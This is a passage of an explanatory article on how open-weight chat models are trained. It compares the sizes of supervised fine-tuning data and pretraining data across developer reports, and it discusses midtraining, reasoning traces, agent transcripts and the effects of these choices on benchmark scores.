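# Supervised fine-tuning data and pretraining data in open-weight chat models

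## What stages turn a text predictor into a chat model?

A chat model is a language model that responds to a user's messages by answering questions, drafting text, writing code and declining some requests. Developers build one in two broad steps. In pretraining, the first and largest step, they train a network to predict how a passage of general text continues. Recent models use trillions of tokens for this step. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of a word. In post-training, which covers all training after that, developers train the same network on a far smaller collection of example conversations and scored answers. The best-known part of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate written responses to prompts.

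Outsiders know about these stages mainly through models that anyone can download. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones. An open-weight model has public weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. A fully open model, such as Pythia, SmolLM or Marin, also comes with its training data and training code. Lambert places Nvidia's Nemotron between the two because Nvidia publishes much of the data but not all of it. People can use the weights to run and modify a model, but the weights don't list the documents it was trained on, so for most open-weight models the developer's own account is the only evidence about the data.

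Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025, is a convenient example because it is fully open. In its announcement, *Olmo 3*, Ai2 uses the term "model flow" for the whole chain of stages, datasets and intermediate versions behind a model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) show that flow as two blocks in the technical report, also titled *Olmo 3*. Base model training consists of pretraining, followed by midtraining and then long-context extension. Post-training consists of SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

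### Pretraining and the base model

A pretraining item is a stretch of ordinary text. For Olmo 3 it might come from a web page, an academic PDF converted to plain text, a file of computer code or an encyclopedia article. The training software strings documents together and cuts the result into sequences of 8,192 tokens. Nobody has to label anything. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the text itself supplies the right answer. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

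$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before position $t$. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.1 to the sum. If it gave the token a probability of 0.01, the position adds about 4.6. Training adjusts $\theta$ a little after each batch of sequences so that the sum falls. (Software usually divides by the number of tokens, which changes the scale and nothing else.)

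A model can lower this loss by learning anything that improves its predictions, such as spelling, facts, Python syntax or the usual layout of a quiz. An epoch is one full pass over a dataset. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained for one epoch on its pretraining mix, and the 32-billion-parameter model trained for slightly less than one, although the mix contained up to seven copies of the highest-quality web text.

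Pretraining and the two shorter stages after it produce a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. A base model may respond to a question with similar questions instead of an answer. For example, given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, according to the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter. The Decoder published a real example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 produced similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang.

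In both cases, the base model is doing what the loss trained it to do. Questions on the web often appear in lists, such as worksheets and quizzes, so another question is quite a likely continuation. The model may well have learned the name of the French capital during pretraining, and a user can often get it by typing "The capital of France is", which makes the answer the most likely next word. But nothing in the training objective makes the model treat a bare question as a request.

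### Midtraining and long-context extension

Midtraining uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but changes the mix of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) defines it as an intermediate phase that mixes specialized material, such as code and mathematics, with general pretraining data. Under this definition, training on the specialized material alone would be continued pretraining.

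An Olmo 3 midtraining item might be a Reddit thread that another model rewrote as a multiple-choice question, a maths problem with a solution in Python, or a code file with its middle section hidden for the model to fill in. Some items are already in the form of instructions with responses, which makes the two blocks harder to tell apart. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, midtraining raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 23.5 to 59.8 on a group of maths benchmarks and from 19.8 to 31.9 on coding. Much of the finished model's skill is therefore in place before post-training begins.

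Up to this point the model has worked with at most 8,192 tokens at a time, which is too few for a long report or a long chain of reasoning. Long-context extension raises the limit to 65,536. The new documents are typically long scientific papers. Ai2 inserted questions into some of these papers that require reading across a whole section, such as how many times a given word occurs in it. The model learns to use text from far back in the sequence, but its other abilities can get worse. In an early trial, a mix of mostly long documents lowered scores on a set of general benchmarks by 2.5 points, while a mix with about one-third long documents lowered them by 0.8. Ai2 used the second mix.

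Developers don't always follow this conventional order. Ettinger and colleagues note that Meta extended the context of Llama 3.1 before midtraining, that Alibaba did so after midtraining for Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and that Zhipu waited until after SFT for GLM 4.5.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so chat software uses a template to turn a conversation into one. The chat template is a fixed pattern that wraps each message in special markers. These show where the message starts and ends and whether it is a user message, an assistant message, or a system message, which holds standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. To get a reply, the software adds the marker that opens an assistant message and lets the model continue until it produces the marker that closes one. A chat model is therefore still predicting text, in this case the assistant's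 next message in a transcript.

Each supervised fine-tuning (SFT) example pairs a prompt with a response for the model to imitate. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons before it answers, the response contains a long step-by-step reasoning trace followed by the final answer. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday chat, the response is a direct reply or a call to an outside tool. The Think models trained on their SFT data for two epochs.

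The loss is the pretraining loss with most of the prompt's work taken out. Let $R$ be the set of positions that belong to the response. Then

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in R} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Take a conversation of two lines, in which the user asks "What is the capital of France?" and the assistant replies "The capital of France is Paris." Count each word and each punctuation mark as one token. The question has seven tokens and the reply has seven. Under the pretraining loss all fourteen would add a term, and so would the template's markers. Under the SFT loss only the reply's seven tokens count, plus the marker that closes the assistant's message, from which the model learns when to stop. That makes eight terms. The one for "Paris" is

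$$-\log p_\theta(\text{Paris} \mid \text{the question, the markers, "The capital of France is"})$$

so the question still matters. Leaving tokens out of the sum in this way is known as loss masking, and the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out that masked tokens continue to serve as context. Raschka also gives the reason for the practice. In an item with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens, an unmasked loss would devote about 95% of its terms to the prompt, and training would mostly teach the model to reproduce what users type. In longer conversations, developers either count every assistant message or count only the last one, according to the RLHF Book.

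To show this change, the same chapter suggests an exercise in which a base model from the earlier OLMo 2 family, with about a billion parameters, is fine-tuned on No Robots, a small set of human-written examples. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces garbled role markers. After a few hundred updates, it responds to the same prompts with short answers that end where they should. SFT has made the model much more likely to follow a question inside the template with an answer than with another question.

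When Ettinger and colleagues put the chat template's markers into midtraining data, the resulting base model scattered them through its output, and its score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. With the same template written in ordinary text, the model scored 46.02. Most of the drop to 0 occurred because the scoring software could no longer find the answers, so it doesn't show a loss of mathematical ability. Ai2 still kept the markers out of the training data until SFT.

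### Preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Training on example responses eventually stops improving a model. Preference tuning instead uses items that each contain one prompt and two responses, one of them marked as better. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. For the Think models, the developers took the better response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the worse one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, rather than asking people to choose. They assumed that the larger model would usually reason better.

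The model learns from the contrast between the two responses in such a pair. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT and averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. More SFT on the better responses alone lowered the average to 64.5, while preference tuning on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Because the better responses were the same in both runs, this is fairly direct evidence that SFT examples and preference pairs teach different things, though it comes from only one model and one set of pairs.

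In reinforcement learning (RL) the training item contains no response to copy. It consists of a prompt and a means of scoring whatever the model writes. For a maths problem, a program compares the final answer with a reference and awards 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests. For an instruction with precise constraints, such as a word limit, small functions check each constraint, and for open-ended chat another language model gives a score between 0 and 1. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response $y_i$ to a prompt $x$ receives an "advantage", its own reward minus the group's average:

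$$A_i = r(x, y_i) - \text{mean}_j \, r(x, y_j)$$

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and gets one right. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempt more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Ai2's software discards such groups. The gains are clearest on tasks where a program can check the result. On IFEval, a benchmark of precise instruction-following, the 7-billion-parameter Think model scored 77.9 after SFT, 75.9 after preference tuning and 88.2 after RL.

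Many models skip part of this sequence. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 RL-Zero with RL directly from the base model, and the OpenThoughts3 project trained its reasoning model with SFT alone.

### What "alignment" means in these reports

Developers often say that post-training aligns a model, a usage that goes back at least to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). It introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human-written demonstrations and then, through RL, on human rankings of its outputs. OpenAI said GPT-3 was not aligned with its users because it had learned to predict the next word on the internet rather than to do safely what a user wanted. Being aligned meant following instructions and being helpful, and Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) summed up the aim as a model that was more honest and less toxic. It also came to mean declining harmful requests,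 which conflicts with following every instruction. OpenAI warned that a model better at following instructions might be easier to misuse, and that it would have to learn to refuse some of them. The Olmo 3 data covers both aims, with prompts from safety collections such as WildJailbreak alongside the chat, maths and code. AI safety researchers often use "alignment" more broadly, to include what a system is aiming at as well as how it responds to requests. The name of a training stage also doesn't settle how much alignment happens in it. Ettinger and colleagues observe that earlier work treated preference tuning mainly as a way to fit a model to human values and preferences, whereas they used it largely to improve reasoning.

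## What sizes do developers report, and how have they changed since 2023?

In July 2023 Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on 27,540 human-written examples. With the model's 4,096-token window, two passes over them came to at most about 226 million tokens, compared with 2 trillion in pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, November 2026) reports 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and 330 billion tokens of SFT for the team's largest model. That model used about 7.5 times as many pretraining tokens as Llama 2 and more than 1,000 times as many SFT tokens. Its SFT run used more tokens than the 300 billion OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3.

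The SFT share (SFT tokens divided by pretraining tokens) rose from at most about 0.01% for Llama 2 to 2.2% for the largest K2-Horizon model. Most of the other shares that can be calculated fall between these two.

### The published figures

In 2024 developers mostly counted SFT data in examples. DeepSeek used 1.5 million examples for DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba used more than 1 million for Qwen2.5, each for two epochs. Ai2's Tülu 3, a post-training recipe for Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, had about 939,000 prompts. Meta's Llama 3 report broke the SFT data down by percentage but didn't give the total. An example can be a one-line answer or a book-length transcript, so these counts don't show how large the SFT data was relative to the pretraining data.

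Token counts became more common in 2025. Hugging Face trained the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 for four epochs on 1.8 billion SFT tokens, and the K2 Team trained the model described in *K2-V2* (2025) for three epochs on 17.4 billion. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev et al., 2026) gives separate totals for two versions of a coding model from the software company JetBrains, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. *Domyn-Small* (Angarano, Bertolotti et al.) breaks down the SFT data of a European 10-billion-parameter model by task, by language and by whether the response contains a reasoning trace.

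Other developers describe the SFT stage without giving its size. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) explain where the SFT data came from and how they processed it, but give no count. Upstage, a Korean company, says the composition of its SFT data is outside the scope of its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). A third kind of gap arises when a developer builds on somebody else's model. For *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026), Nvidia started from Mistral's Ministral 3 base models, trained them on another 1.3 trillion tokens, and then used 45 billion tokens for SFT. The SFT tokens equal 3.5% of the 1.3 trillion, but that figure leaves out the training Mistral had already done.

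In the table below, the token counts for both SFT and pretraining include repeats, so a dataset used three times counts three times. JetBrains, for instance, passed its raw code through pretraining three times. "Not published" means the developer's report gives no figure, even if people can download the data and count it.

| Model | Date | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining and context extension | SFT examples | SFT tokens | SFT share |
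|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 2 trillion | none | 27,540 | not published | not published |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | about 800 billion | not published | not published | not published |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 14.8 trillion | two context stages | 1.5 million | not published | not published |
| Qwen2.5 | Dec 2024 | 18 trillion | not published | over 1 million | not published | not published |
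| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | 11.2 trillion | about 140 billion | not published | 7.2 billion (1.8 billion × 4) | 0.06% |
| *K2-V2* | 2025 | about 12 trillion | four stages | about 10 million | 52 billion (17.4 billion × 3) | 0.43% |
| Trinity Large, Sirovatka and colleagues | Feb 2026 | 17 trillion | 117 billion | not published | not published | not published |
| Mellum 2 Instruct, Kojic and colleagues | May 2026 | 10.65 trillion | 117 billion | 119,334 packed sequences | 47 billion (3 epochs) | 0.44% |
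| Mellum 2 Thinking, Kojic and colleagues | May 2026 | 10.65 trillion | 117 billion | 425,322 packed sequences | 167 billion (3 epochs) | 1.6% |
| Domyn-Small, Angarano and colleagues | May 2026 | about 9 trillion | 503 billion | 3.85 million | 13.9 billion (12.29 billion × 1.13) | 0.15% |
| *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* | July 2026 | Ministral 3's, plus 1.3 trillion | none listed | not published | 45 billion | unknown |
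| Solar Open 2, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | July 2026 | 10 trillion | about 1.9 trillion | not published | not published | not published |
| *K2-Horizon* 7B | Nov 2026 | about 22 trillion | four stages | stated in tokens | 250 billion | 1.1% |
| *K2-Horizon* 375B | Nov 2026 | 15.1 trillion | about 1.9 trillion | stated in tokens | 330 billion | 2.2% |

A few of these rows depend on how one divides the training stages. Before SFT, Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 for four passes over 35 billion tokens of reasoning examples, a stage it called midtraining. Counting that data as post-training gives a set of about 37 billion tokens instead of 1.8 billion. The Domyn-Small figure leaves out a further maths-focused run of about 3,000 training steps on part of the same SFT mixture.

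Some of the largest developers no longer have a single SFT stage to measure. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each area, such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, using SFT and then RL. It then trained a single model to match the experts on text that the single model had written itself, a method called on-policy distillation. Upstage did much the same with twelve specialists, after a general round of SFT. The experts' SFT tokens would add up to a large number, but the final model never trained directly on most of those examples.

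Distillation also complicates the pretraining side. Nvidia pretrained the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on a 25-trillion-token corpus. It distilled the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) from the next-larger Nemotron 3 model, using 1 trillion tokens. Dividing the SFT tokens by that 1 trillion would overstate the SFT share, because the teacher had a full pretraining run behind it. Nvidia also publishes post-training data, but the collection listed in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers both SFT and RL, so its size isn't the size of the SFT run.

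### Reasoning traces

Longer responses are the clearest cause of growth. A reasoning trace is usually much longer than the answer that follows it. Angarano and colleagues published enough detail to measure this. Of their 3.85 million examples, 53.8% contain a trace, and those examples hold 83.3% of the tokens. Examples with a trace average about 4,900 tokens, and those without average about 1,200. For the assistant's side alone, which is the part the model learns to write, the averages are about 4,600 and 450, a tenfold difference.

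Part of that gap comes from the choice of tasks. The developers used traces mainly for hard problems and left them out of most examples of instruction following and function calling (where the model uses an outside program). A hard maths problem would have a fairly long solution even without a trace. But the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole tenfold difference.

Kojic and colleagues started both the Instruct and Thinking versions of Mellum 2 from the same base model and the same mix of data. For each version, they packed the examples into sequences of 131,072 tokens and trained for three epochs. The Instruct version had 119,334 sequences, or 15.6 billion tokens per epoch. The Thinking version had 425,322 sequences, or 55.7 billion tokens per epoch, which is 3.6 times as many.

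But the factor of 3.6 combines the effects of three differences between the versions, and the published numbers don't separate them. The developers deleted the reasoning for Instruct and kept it for Thinking, which makes the Thinking set longer. For Thinking, they also dropped every conversation without reasoning, which makes the set smaller, and turned each conversation of several turns into as many as five training items, which makes it bigger again by repeating text.

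### Several training items from one conversation

This repetition inflates both example counts and token counts. The K2 Team also did it for *K2-V2*, whose chat template saves space by removing the reasoning from every assistant message except the latest. In a five-turn conversation, the model would therefore see only the last reasoning trace. To train on all five, the team turned the conversation into five examples, each ending at a different assistant message and including everything before it.

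Suppose each of the five exchanges takes 1,000 tokens. Stored once, the conversation has 5,000 tokens. Cut up this way, it has

$$1{,}000 + 2{,}000 + 3{,}000 + 4{,}000 + 5{,}000 = 15{,}000$$

tokens, and it counts as five examples. The model still learns to write only five replies. (This ignores the length of the traces, which appear once each.) The extra 10,000 tokens are earlier turns that the model reads again as context.

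Few developers report the number of loss tokens, the tokens that add a term to the SFT loss. This number is probably a better measure than total tokens of how much text the model was trained to imitate. The K2 Team reports about 10 billion loss tokens in a dataset of 17.4 billion tokens, and Angarano and colleagues report 10.4 billion out of 12.29 billion.

### Responses written by models

Llama 2's 27,540 fine-tuning examples were expensive because people wrote them. Meta stopped there partly because the results were already good. It had also found that a small set from its own annotators worked better than millions from outside datasets. Once developers accepted responses from other models, they could generate another million examples, limited mainly by computing time.

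In April 2024, Meta's model card for Llama 3 listed more than 10 million human-annotated examples in the fine-tuning data. Three months later, the card for Llama 3.1 listed more than 25 million synthetic ones. Meta didn't separate SFT from preference data in either total, so neither belongs in the table. DeepSeek used an internal version of its R1 reasoning model to generate the reasoning examples for DeepSeek-V3. For other tasks, an older DeepSeek model generated the responses and people checked them.

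By 2025 the K2 Team was collecting questions from public datasets and discarding most of the existing answers. It had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, write new answers at three levels of reasoning effort. It also used the model to simulate maths lessons, playing both a student who solves a problem and a teacher who has the solution and gives hints. In some of the resulting training conversations the assistant is the student, and in others it is the teacher who assesses the user's work.

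*K2-Horizon* used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to invent the tasks as well as carry them out, so the supply of questions no longer limits the size of the dataset.

A teacher model, whose responses become training data for another model, can also answer the same question many times. The OpenThoughts3 project collected 16 answers per question, which makes a dataset 16 times larger without adding prompts. People could do this too, but developers are unlikely to pay 16 annotators to solve the same long problem when a model can produce 16 different solutions overnight.

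### Agent transcripts

The newest source of long training examples is the agent transcript, a record of every command and result as a model works on a task over many steps. The model might read files, edit code, run the tests, look at the errors and try again. Sirovatka and colleagues collected a large share of their coding data by running multi-step tasks in OpenCode, a program that lets a model work on a codebase, and saving the edits, tool calls and test results. They wanted to teach the whole cycle of editing and testing, whereas older coding data often showed only the finished program.

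*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes an SFT set of about 100,000 transcripts, averaging 45,000 tokens each, for an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. By comparison, about 98% of the examples in the K2-V2 set were under 8,000 tokens. Angarano and colleagues removed anything over 32,600 tokens from their dataset, so they would have excluded a transcript of average length from the agent's set.

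K2-Horizon's developers built it mainly for agent work and trained it on very long transcripts with very little filtering. In the first part of SFT, the 375-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens of transcripts, including some in which the teacher model got the task wrong. In the second part, it trained a second time on 50 billion of those tokens, all from correct transcripts. A developer who kept only correct transcripts from the start would have reported a smaller number. SFT took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 for RL.

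The team also ran the stages in an unusual order, starting with RL, testing the result, and then using SFT to fix the weaknesses it had found, such as trouble with unfamiliar agent software. For Llama 2, SFT was the first step in making a base model answer questions at all. Some of the thousandfold growth reflects this change of purpose, so it doesn't show how much data is now needed to make a model chat.

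### More examples or longer examples?

The size of an SFT set is the number of examples multiplied by their average length. Four developers give enough information to work out both figures.

| SFT set | Examples | Average tokens per example | Tokens in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540 | at most 4,096 | at most 113 million |
| *K2-V2* (2025) | about 10 million | about 1,740 | 17.4 billion |
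| Domyn-Small, Angarano and colleagues (2026) | 3.85 million | about 3,200 | 12.29 billion |
| 35B agent, *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) | about 100,000 | about 45,000 | about 4.5 billion |

Between Llama 2 and K2-V2, the number of examples rose about 360-fold. Average example length can't explain much of the difference in tokens, and may even have fallen. By contrast, the agent's dataset has fewer than four times as many examples as Llama 2's, but each is at least eleven times as long. It has only 1% as many examples as the K2-V2 set but about a quarter as many tokens.

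Example counts jumped from tens of thousands to around a million between 2023 and 2024, as model-written responses became normal. Since then, published counts have ranged from about 100,000 to about 10 million, and much of the growth in tokens has come from longer examples. The timing is approximate because this is a small and mixed group of models. The three later datasets also served different purposes.

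The length of examples affects the make-up of a dataset as well as its size. Domyn-Small has similar numbers of maths and instruction-following examples (538,533 and 462,915), but maths accounts for 20.4% of the tokens and instruction following for only 3.8%. Since the loss has one term per response token, long examples usually get most of the weight in training. Adding reasoning traces to the maths data therefore shrinks the token share of everything else, even if the developer removes no examples.

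### Developers who cut their data

Not all SFT datasets have grown. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it had used Llama models to judge the difficulty of its SFT examples and had removed more than half of the data as too easy. It then fine-tuned the model lightly on the rest. For Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in the family, Meta cut 95% of the SFT data.

Meta said it made the cut for the smaller models because SFT and preference tuning can constrain a model too much. This limited exploration in the RL stage that followed, according to Meta, and lowered accuracy, especially in reasoning, coding and maths. The explanation fits how RL works, because the training signal comes from differences between a model's attempts at the same problem. If SFT has taught the model to approach every problem in the same way, its attempts will be alike and provide less signal. For Behemoth,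 Meta gave a more general reason, that the cut was necessary for quality and efficiency.

Meta didn't publish the dataset's size before or after the removal, or a comparison between a model trained on all of it and one trained on the remainder. Evidence from other developers is mixed at best. Kojic and colleagues ran RL on Mellum 2 Instruct after 47 billion tokens of SFT. Its score on a set of problems from the AIME maths competition rose from 29.9 to 41.7, and its score on a test of multi-turn tool use rose from 43.1 to 66.3. RL therefore still produced large gains after heavy SFT, but whether it would have worked better after lighter SFT is unknown, since nobody trained that version. The concern that heavy SFT restricts exploration during RL also applies less to K2-Horizon's largest model, because its SFT came after RL.

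*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a more drastic cut for a small Chinese and English model. Its developers reduced more than 10 million pairs of instructions and responses to fewer than 100,000. They grouped similar examples and sampled across the groups to keep the set varied, and used a reward model to score quality. They also wrote and labelled new examples of the types of instruction that the fine-tuned model handled badly. Their final dataset is closer in size to Llama 2's than to DeepSeek-V3's.

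Domyn-Small's developers arrived at 3.85 million SFT examples by cutting down the largest collections of reasoning data and keeping the smaller, hand-curated ones whole. A light SFT stage sometimes reflects limited computing time rather than data quality. Sirovatka and colleagues spent most of their time on the computing cluster on pretraining, and they describe the model they released as preliminary for that reason.

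### Very small models

The shares so far all come from models pretrained on trillions of tokens, but the share can be much higher for smaller models. One very small model was pretrained on 1.485 billion tokens and fine-tuned on 323 million, so its SFT data was 21.8% the size of its pretraining data. That is ten times the share of the largest K2-Horizon model, with about a thousandth as much SFT data.

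The share is high because the pretraining total is so low. A developer can shrink the pretraining corpus by a factor of ten thousand to suit a tiny model, but the SFT data doesn't shrink at the same rate because it still has to include messages such as greetings, questions, rewriting requests and follow-up questions.

Parameter count alone doesn't determine the SFT share, though. In the K2-Horizon family, the share is 1.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.2% for the 375-billion-parameter model, because the smaller model had more pretraining (about 22 trillion tokens against 15.1 trillion) and less SFT.

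## Where does pretraining end when instruction data is mixed in earlier?

The SFT share counts only the instruction data used in SFT, so it leaves out the part that some developers now put into midtraining. Olmo 3 is the easiest case to check because Ai2 published the size of every source in the model's 100-billion-token midtraining mix.

### Instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining

Ai2 included two kinds of data in the mix specifically to prepare the model for post-training. Nine sets of reasoning traces contain about 8.3 billion tokens, and two sets of instructions with responses contain another 6.1 billion. Together they make up 14.4% of the mix.

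The smaller instruction set has 1.1 billion tokens and comes from the SFT data for Tülu 3. Ettinger and colleagues put blank lines between the messages and trained on the result as ordinary text. Many of these conversations therefore count both as SFT data for Tülu 3 and as base-model data for Olmo 3. The larger set comes from Flan, a collection of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions.

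The 7-billion-parameter model trained on instructions and traces again during long-context extension, because 33 billion of that stage's 50 billion tokens came from the midtraining mix. If Ai2 sampled the mix evenly, those 33 billion tokens included about 4.8 billion tokens of this material, bringing the total before SFT to roughly 19 billion.

SFT for the Think version used 45.4 billion tokens, compared with about 5.9 trillion in pretraining, which gives an SFT share of 0.77%. Adding the earlier data raises the share to about 1.1%. The relative increase is much larger for the Instruct version, whose own SFT set has only 3.4 billion tokens. Adding the earlier data raises its share from 0.06% to about 0.4%, more than six times as much.

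These totals depend on what one counts as instruction data. The mix also contains 13.9 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers, and including them would raise the share from 14.4% to about 28%. Some of the 19 billion tokens of synthetic maths are also problems with solutions. Tokens aren't directly comparable between stages either, because the SFT loss excludes prompts and the midtraining loss includes them. The 19 billion is a rough guide to what the model had seen, and it doesn't mean that Ai2 could have cut 19 billion tokens from SFT.

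### What the midtraining mix did to the scores

The 7-billion-parameter model's gains during midtraining, such as the rise from 23.5 to 59.8 in maths, can't all be attributed to instruction data, since about 19% of the mix was synthetic maths and another 20% was code. Ai2 made some of the maths data by generating 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a benchmark that is part of the maths average. It also lowered the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, to zero during the stage, which can raise scores regardless of the data.

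Ettinger and colleagues ran a more direct test on an earlier version of the mix. They trained once with the instructions and traces and once without them, keeping the total at 100 billion tokens. Including them improved the base model on every group of benchmarks, raising the maths average from 43.1 to 48.7 and the coding average from 23.3 to 24.4. But the 5.6-point gain in maths is small compared with the 36 points that the whole stage added.

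That test treats instructions and traces as one package. Two deliberately lopsided mixes, also of 100 billion tokens, separate them.

| Midtraining mix | Maths | Code | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra web text, questions and instructions; no maths, code or traces | 27.5 | 11.9 | 72.5 |
| Extra maths, code and traces; no questions or instructions | 60.8 | 35.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 73.1 |

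The model did best in maths and code when trained without instruction data, and badly when trained with extra instruction data but no maths or code data. Without questions and instructions, it mainly got worse at question answering. The traces may well have contributed to the maths result, but these runs don't separate their effect from that of the maths and code data.

Instruction data can also raise scores by exposing the model to test questions. Flan is built from existing benchmarks, so it can contain questions that developers later use for testing. Ai2 found whole validation or test sets in its midtraining sources and removed every match it could detect, including more than 60,000 training examples from the reading benchmark DROP. Training on the cleaned data gave noticeably lower scores on DROP and some other benchmarks, though part of that decline may reflect the loss of legitimate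 practice examples. A developer that mixes in instruction data without this cleaning could easily mistake the effect of leaked questions for an improvement in the base model.

### Midtraining as a bridge

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation of why training on data before SFT can improve the model after SFT. Code and maths look very different from ordinary web text, so a model that goes straight from web text to a small SFT set in one of these areas has to change a lot in a short time. Midtraining can make part of that change first, so SFT has to change the model less and should do less damage to what it already knows.

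To test this, they trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on 128 billion tokens. The control models trained only on web text. For the others, they mixed in one of five kinds of data partway through: code, maths, Flan instructions, general-knowledge questions or higher-quality web pages. They then fine-tuned every model on several small datasets, including Python code, the GSM8K maths problems and LIMA, a set of general chat examples. The table shows the 1-billion-parameter model's loss (lower is better) on unseen examples from three of these datasets.

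| Data mixed in before SFT | Python | GSM8K | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (web text only) | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 |
| 20% code | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.315 |
| 12% maths | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.310 |
| 5% Flan instructions | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 |

The code and maths data each prepared the model for their own subject. The Flan instructions made almost no difference in any area, even though they look most like SFT data. None of the mixes helped much with general chat. These results suggest that a match in subject matters more than the question-and-answer format. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the models were small and Flan made up only 5% of its mix, a smaller share than the other datasets had in theirs.

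Liu and colleagues also measured how close each mix was to each SFT dataset by comparing how often individual tokens occur in the two. They call the result the proximity advantage:

$$\text{PA}(M \to T) = \text{prox}(M, T) - \text{prox}(\text{web text}, T)$$

Here $M$ is the midtraining mix, $T$ is the SFT dataset and prox is the similarity score. Mixes with a higher proximity advantage gave larger improvements, with a correlation of 0.869 for the 70-million-parameter model and weaker correlations for larger ones. The measure ignores word order, so it detects a shared subject but barely distinguishes a question from a statement. Most pairs of mix and dataset showed hardly any change, so a few code and maths pairs probably account for much of the correlation.

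The claim about damage has some mathematics behind it. Let $J_P$ be the loss on pretraining text and $J_T$ the loss on the SFT data. SFT starts from parameters $\theta_0$ and takes $K$ steps of size $\eta$. Under standard smoothness assumptions,

$$J_P(\theta_K) - J_P(\theta_0) \le -\eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle \nabla J_P(\theta_k), \nabla J_T(\theta_k) \rangle + L_P\,\eta\,\big(J_T(\theta_0) - J_T^\star\big)$$

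The left side is the amount of forgetting. The first term on the right is large when the steps that reduce the loss on the SFT data make the model worse at the pretraining text. The second term depends on how far the starting SFT loss $J_T(\theta_0)$ is above its lowest possible value $J_T^\star$. The constant $L_P$ is an upper bound on how sharply the pretraining loss curves. Midtraining on related data lowers $J_T(\theta_0)$, which shrinks the second term.

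This is only an upper limit, so a smaller right side doesn't guarantee less forgetting. In the experiments, maths midtraining reduced forgetting. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter model with maths midtraining had a web-text loss of 3.018, compared with 3.134 for the control. With code midtraining, which matches GSM8K less closely, the loss was 3.158.

The timing of the specialised data mattered too. In tests on the two smallest models, a mix with 80% code worked best when it began early in training. When it began after 105 billion tokens, it did worse than a mix with only 10% code. Any single total of instruction tokens, including the one for Olmo 3 above, therefore omits timing, which can change the data's effect.

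A similar pattern appears when RL comes next instead of SFT. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models on invented arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. RL couldn't teach a model to solve problems in a new setting if that setting had made up 0.1% or less of pretraining. With 1%, RL worked even on problems much harder than the examples the model had seen in that setting. In another experiment, they used part of a fixed compute budget for midtraining on problems like those in the RL stage. This did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than using the whole budget for RL.

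### Pretraining on nothing but instructions

Instruction data can go into pretraining as well as midtraining. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) pretrained models on instruction-and-answer pairs alone.

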